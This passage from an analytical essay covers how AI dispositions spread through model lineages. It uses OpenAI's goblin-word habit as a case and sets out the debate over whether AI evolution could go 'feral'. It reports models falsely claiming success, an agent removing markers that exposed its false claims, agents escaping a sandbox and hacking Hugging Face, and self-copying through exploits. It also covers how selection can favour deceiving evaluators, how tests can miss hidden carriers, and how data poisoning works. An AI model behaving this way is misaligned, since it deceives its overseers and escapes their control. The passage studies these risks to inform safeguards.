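Researchers can also try to predict a model's missing parent from the rest of the Hub's records, but a good score on that task may mean little. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined a test in which a program has to identify the base model of a derived one. Listing the model names in the derived model's card in order of appearance put the right answer first 54% of the time. This scored 0.542 on the test's main measure, close to the best published method's 0.559. Listing names fails for models whose makers never mention a parent, which are the models that matter most.

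Weight-based methods cannot detect distillation, because a model trained on another's outputs need not share any weights with it. The missing branches therefore include every case where a disposition passed through text alone. In the next case, the evidence is strongest for transmission through text.

### The creature words in OpenAI's models

Companies that sell access to closed models rarely publish the models' weights or lineages, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to report. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces an odd habit through several versions of GPT-5, which had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

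OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and the company was checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody considered this especially alarming.

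The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, which was instructed to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instruction explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward intended to encourage the Nerdy style. When staff compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, the reward was higher for those with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. Like the reward that taught Cedar to report success falsely, it reinforced behaviour its designers had not intended.

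OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers given under the Nerdy instruction. Yet as creature words became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instruction, though they remained much rarer there. For example, if mentions under Nerdy doubled from ten to twenty per thousand answers, mentions elsewhere might double from one to two per ten thousand.

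OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures. The models then produced more of these answers, and OpenAI reused some model answers as examples in later fine-tuning, which made creature words still more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI did not report an experiment that trained the same model without the reused answers, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase in creature words came from the loop.

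In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 fell once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, banning talk of goblins and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

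This is good evidence that a rewarded habit can spread beyond the setting in which developers rewarded it and reappear in a later model. It does not establish how GPT-5.5 acquired the habit, which might have come from an earlier model's weights, reused answers or training with the same faulty reward. In its account, OpenAI directly supports the reused-answers explanation but does not say whether GPT-5.5 inherited any weights. If the habit came only through text, Hull's objection to the word "Lamarckian" would apply.

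The published figures are also insufficient to calculate λ. They compare a word's frequency before and after a launch, but don't include its starting frequency or the level the training was pushing it towards. A 175% rise could take a word from 4 to 11 mentions per million answers or from 4 to 11 per thousand.

Developers might catch and counter a harmful habit earlier, because they test for dishonesty and train against it, whereas nobody at OpenAI had a reason to test for goblins. But a harmful habit might also be harder to find. Anyone can count the word "goblin" and delete the examples that contain it, but no particular word identifies a false report of success. Subliminal learning also shows that some traits can pass between closely related models even through text that never mentions them. Even though the goblin habit was easy to see, about four months passed between the first measurement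 and the removal of the reward, and by then the next model was already in training.

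## How quickly a harmful disposition could become fixed

A delay like the one in the creature-word case matters more the further a disposition can spread in the meantime. A useful measure is the number of generations until half of all new models have the disposition, since a single unaffected model prevents complete fixation. A harmful disposition can reach half of new models by four main routes. The numbers below are calculated from invented assumptions, except where they come from a named study.

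### A base model that already has the disposition

Suppose 60% of developers start from the same base model, which has the disposition when it is released, and 90% of the models built from it keep the disposition. Then 54% of the next generation have it. This is the fastest route because every copy of the base model has the disposition from the start.

How far a disposition can spread from a base model depends on how many developers choose that base. Qwen derivatives make up only about 5% of the models on the Hugging Face Hub, so a disposition they all inherited would still be far from reaching most models there. But a company that serves one model to all its users can change almost all of their conversations with it within days by replacing that model.

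Old models also stay in use for a while. If developers replace a tenth of the models in use each month, and 54% of the replacements have the disposition, then 28% of the models in use will have it after seven months and half will have it after 25 months.

### A flawed reward in common use

Now suppose that no base model has the disposition, but a fifth of developers in each generation use a reward that favours it, and one round of training with this reward instils it half the time. Then λ = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and half of all models have the disposition after seven generations. If every developer used the reward and it worked 60% of the time, 60% of models would have the disposition after one generation and 94% after three.

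The first calculation assumes that a different fifth of developers use the reward each time. If the same fifth always use it, and nobody else builds on their models, the share stops at 20%. The spread therefore depends on how many developers share the reward, for example by training against the same benchmark. Avoiding carriers cannot prevent fixation if λ is at least as large as s, the disadvantage that avoidance imposes. More effective training does not help either. Lo and Zhao proved that a lineage approaches a wrong target as fast as a right one.

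### Merges and reused outputs

Merging models with equal weights usually weakens a disposition, so it spreads through merging only if the models that carry it get most of the weight. For example, every developer might merge their own model with the same popular carrier and give the carrier 80% of the weight. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, about half of the broad misalignment survived at that weight, so a weakened form could reach every model in one generation.

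Reused outputs can carry a disposition further, but mainly between closely related models. In the letter-counting experiment, a student closed about 24% of the gap with a teacher built on the same model. If each generation of a line learned from that same teacher and kept what it gained, the line would be more than halfway to the teacher's level after three generations and more than 90% of the way after nine. If each generation instead started from a fresh copy of the original model and learned only from the previous student, the disposition would fall to 24% of its original strength, then 6%, then about 1%.

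### Carriers that leave more descendants

When selection acts alone, a disposition's advantage s and its starting share determine how quickly it spreads. A disposition that starts in 1% of models reaches half of them in 48 generations if s is 0.1, and in seven if carriers leave twice as many descendants as other models.

Selection can also be quick when the population is small. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of 20 AI agents. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each round, every agent answered an arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency. In one market, agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a randomly reworded copy of a successful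 agent's prompt.

After 25 rounds of this market, the descendants of one founding agent made up 93% of the population on average, and all of it in eight of the ten runs. Only about two agents went bankrupt per round, so the population had been replaced about two and a half times.

Calculating s directly from these figures would overstate it. To grow from one agent in 20 to 93% in 25 rounds, a line has to gain on the others by roughly 25% per round. But in a control where both the agents that left and the parents of their replacements were chosen at random, the leading line still reached 32%. The same calculation gives that line an advantage of roughly 9% per round, although no agent had any. Estimating s from the most successful families on the Hub would exaggerate it in the same way.

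### From generations to years

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 each count as one generation, OpenAI released a new generation about every 52 days. The table shows how long one example of each route would take at that pace and at one generation a week.

| Route | Main limit | Generations to one half | At one week each | At 52 days each |
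|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model has the disposition | share of developers who use that base | 1 | 1 week | 52 days |
| Flawed reward, λ = 0.1 | number of developers who share the reward | 7 | 7 weeks | 1 year |
| Reused outputs from a close relative | relatedness of teacher and student | 3 | 3 weeks | 5 months |
| More descendants, s = 0.1, from 1% | size of the advantage and starting share | 48 | 11 months | 7 years |

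"One half" refers to the share of new models that have the disposition, except in the row for reused outputs, where it refers to the strength of the disposition in a single line.

In Lo and Zhao's example, inherited learning took 22 generations and selection alone took 145. At 52 days per generation, that is about three years with inherited learning and about twenty with selection alone. An automated system with rounds of six or seven hours, like CoEvo-RSI, would complete 22 rounds in about six days and 145 in less than six weeks.

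Five releases may include fewer than five generations, though, because a company can make several releases from one earlier checkpoint or start again from random weights. Public fine-tunes can follow a new base model within days, but most of them have no descendants. The longest lines that Laufer and colleagues found on the Hub ran to nearly 40 generations, so a process that needs 145 generations would not have finished in any of them.

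### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels warn that AI systems may soon meet all the conditions for Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

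They expect AI to evolve much faster than living things because it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. A system might also borrow finished parts from other systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages. In HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper, Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming".

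The calculations above support the claim about speed when a trait is rare and training pushes strongly towards it. But inherited learning works in both scenarios and can spread a correction as fast as a fault, so whether the speed is alarming depends on which traits spread.

Müller and colleagues expect selfish traits to spread in an ecosystem. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulation Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Other programs evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared, though Ray had not rewarded any of this behaviour.

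Müller and colleagues consider catastrophe less likely in a breeder scenario, where humans control AI reproduction, but they doubt that humans will keep that control. Farmers bred animals and plants for traits that did not affect how easily their reproduction could be managed, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may also make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Imperfect control also favours systems that evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues therefore want humans to have complete, centralized control over AI reproduction.

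### The domestication argument

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in May 2026 with an essay in Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and in July with a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is.

His case rests on earlier work with Simon Friederich. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. Companies and their customers want AI systems to be obedient and helpful, so competition between companies need not favour selfishness. On this view, AI systems are domesticated, like dogs, and would become dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they reproduced without human supervision.

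In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the essay, Boudry applies this to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of agents that modify their own code. Müller and colleagues think systems like it are gradually becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry objects that human designers chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have descendants. Even if some systems went feral, he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe.

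Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle to argue that regulators should not wait for certainty when the worst outcome is the collapse of society. They say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and cite a preprint in which models did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it makes an ecosystem possible. According to The Brighter Side of News, their April paper had described known agents as incapable of full self-replication.

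In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that the precautionary principle ignores the benefits people lose by avoiding a technology, citing nuclear energy as an example. He does not address the evidence of self-copying, the part of the rejoinder most relevant to how near a feral system might be. He does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on the most important precaution but disagree about how urgent it is.

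### Who controls reproduction

The disagreement is sharpest over open models. Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model, and many users and competitors choose among the results, the process looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that most domestication worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred animals for their own purposes, which produced many different breeds and made it less likely that all dogs would share one harmful trait.

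His reply is sound if breeders want different things. But if thousands of developers choose their base models from the same leaderboard, they act much like a single breeder, and a disposition that comes with a high score can spread through all their models.

Human control also doesn't guarantee that the traits people select are harmless. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry that AI systems, which people select for usefulness, will not develop a drive to dominate. It argues that this selection instead favours sycophancy, so an AI system confirms a person's unrealistic beliefs and the person becomes more extreme. Sycophancy would then spread because users like it. Boudry says that systems bred to hold people's attention are like cigarettes, which cause harm because companies seek profit, not because of blind evolution. This comparison makes companies responsible for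 the harm, but the trait spreads just as fast as it would under blind evolution. All four routes can operate while humans fully control reproduction.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each successor gets. Humans can refuse to run a design, but they can choose only among the designs the systems produce. These designs need not improve over time. In the simplest version of the model, each program has one possible successor, and fitness can fall in every generation.

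### Whether selecting for ability weakens control

Boudry points out that programmers have for decades selected chess computers for greater ability without the programs becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so the example cannot show what happens when the ability being selected also helps a system operate computers or persuade people.

The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how selection can change a trait that the market does not directly reward or penalize. In the market that charged for tokens, average use fell from 309 to 160 tokens per problem, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Wrong answers carried no penalty there, but agents that used fewer tokens also tended to make more mistakes (token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the study). In a second market that fined agents 500 units for a wrong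 answer, accuracy rose to 94%. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so these changes did not come from agents working out how to earn more.

The experiment shows that developers can select against a trait without meaning to. It doesn't show that selecting for ability makes models harder to control, because it concerned accuracy rather than controllability, and the researchers chose a pair of traits they already knew were linked. That claim would require evidence that ability and controllability are also linked.

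Harris shows how human evaluators could create such a link. Suppose they give each system a score equal to its real ability plus whatever it gains by deceiving them. An honest system with ability 9 scores 9, while a system with ability 8 that gains 3 points by deception scores 11 and gets more descendants. Selection on this score therefore favours deception as well as ability. Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest value the lineage can reach if fitness has an upper bound and every system has some minimum chance of producing a line of copies like itself.

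Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks, which have no human judge to deceive. This would remove one opportunity for deception, but programs can exploit automatic tests too, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did when it removed the markers that revealed false claims. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any ability to adapt to what humans do.

Boudry thinks selection works against deception, because companies retrain models that deceive and so keep the behaviour out of later releases. He also doubts that today's models deceive in the biological sense, since they gain no reproductive advantage from it. But a false report can mislead a user whatever its cause, and retraining works only against deception that someone notices.

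Commenters on *What Does AI Want?* raised a more recent case, in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and hacked Hugging Face's systems. One concluded that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The incident is good evidence that systems people selected for ability can escape human control, but weaker evidence for an ecosystem, which also requires copies that differ, pass on their differences and compete.

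### Testing and filtering

Testing before release slows the spread by removing carriers, but training may produce new ones. If λ is 0.1 and tests catch half of all carriers, the share with the disposition settles at 20% among newly trained models and 11% among released ones. At the same λ, the disposition eventually becomes fixed if tests catch no more than a tenth of carriers.

Rare failures are especially hard to catch. Müller and colleagues stress that tests of complex systems examine behaviour, which is a poor guide to what a system might do in unusual circumstances. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of finding nothing. At ten million conversations a day, the same model would fail about 100 times. Boudry replies, correctly, that breeders also judged animals by what they could see, without knowing any genetics, but a breeder's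 mistake did not reach millions of people within days.

Tests can also select for dispositions they miss. Suppose that 1% of carriers have a version the tests cannot detect, and that the tests reject 90% of the others. With each generation, the hidden version becomes ten times as common relative to the visible one. It makes up half of the surviving carriers after two generations and 91% after three. Stricter tests of the same kind speed this up, although they also reduce the total number of carriers. Testers can counter this by changing their tests, so that no single version escapes every time.

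Filtering the training data limits spread through reused outputs if developers know what to look for, but it may have to be very thorough. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could teach a trigger phrase to models of every size they tried. A filter that removed 90% of 10,000 such documents would leave 1,000, about four times as many as needed. Filtering also doesn't remove a disposition that a model inherits through its weights.

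### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Once developers have found a disposition, they can go back to a checkpoint that lacks it. If a company has saved 32 successive checkpoints and the disposition persisted once it appeared, the company can find where it began in five tests, because each test halves the number of candidates. It then has to repeat the useful training that came after that point. The disposition will return unless the company also changes the data or reward that caused it. Corrective training often takes less compute, though it can leave traces of the disposition that standard tests miss.

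The longer a harmful disposition goes unnoticed, the more work has to be repeated. At 52 days per release, a four-month delay like the one in the creature-word case is long enough for two more releases.

A company that runs its model on its own computers can make the change for all its users at once, but not after it has published the weights. Hugging Face can delete a download page, but the files already on other people's computers still work, and so do the models developers have made from them. The publisher may not know whom to warn, since many models on the site have no documented parent. If 80% of developers switch to a corrected version and the rest build as many models from the faulty one as before, 20% of new models will still come from the faulty one.

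In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and merges, which would help them find the descendants of a faulty model. They also propose that each released variant carry a digital signature that its maker can revoke. Revocation works only if the software running the model checks the signature, and anyone who has the weights can use software that does not.

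Published models mostly fall out of use because people move on to better ones. If users replace a tenth of the remaining faulty models with sound ones each month, half are out of use after about seven months and 90% after about 22. But the files remain, and a developer who doesn't know about the fault can start a new line from them years later.

### Diversity of base models

Testing, filtering and returning to an earlier checkpoint all depend on somebody recognizing the disposition. If tests miss it, developers won't know what to filter out or have a reason to go back. Using different base models still limits the damage, because a disposition that spreads through the weights of one model family cannot reach another that way.

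Suppose that any new base model has a 10% chance of containing a disposition that no test detects. If all developers build on one base, there is a 10% chance that every model starts with the disposition. If they divide equally among five bases with independent risks, that chance falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one family is affected rises to 41%. The expected share of affected models is 10% in both cases. With five families, somebody may also notice a disposition that no test was designed to find, because one family behaves differently from the other four, and sound models are available to replace the faulty ones.

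The risks are independent only if the companies train their models independently. If all five use the same flawed reward, or train on the same data, the disposition can appear in every family without any weights passing between them.
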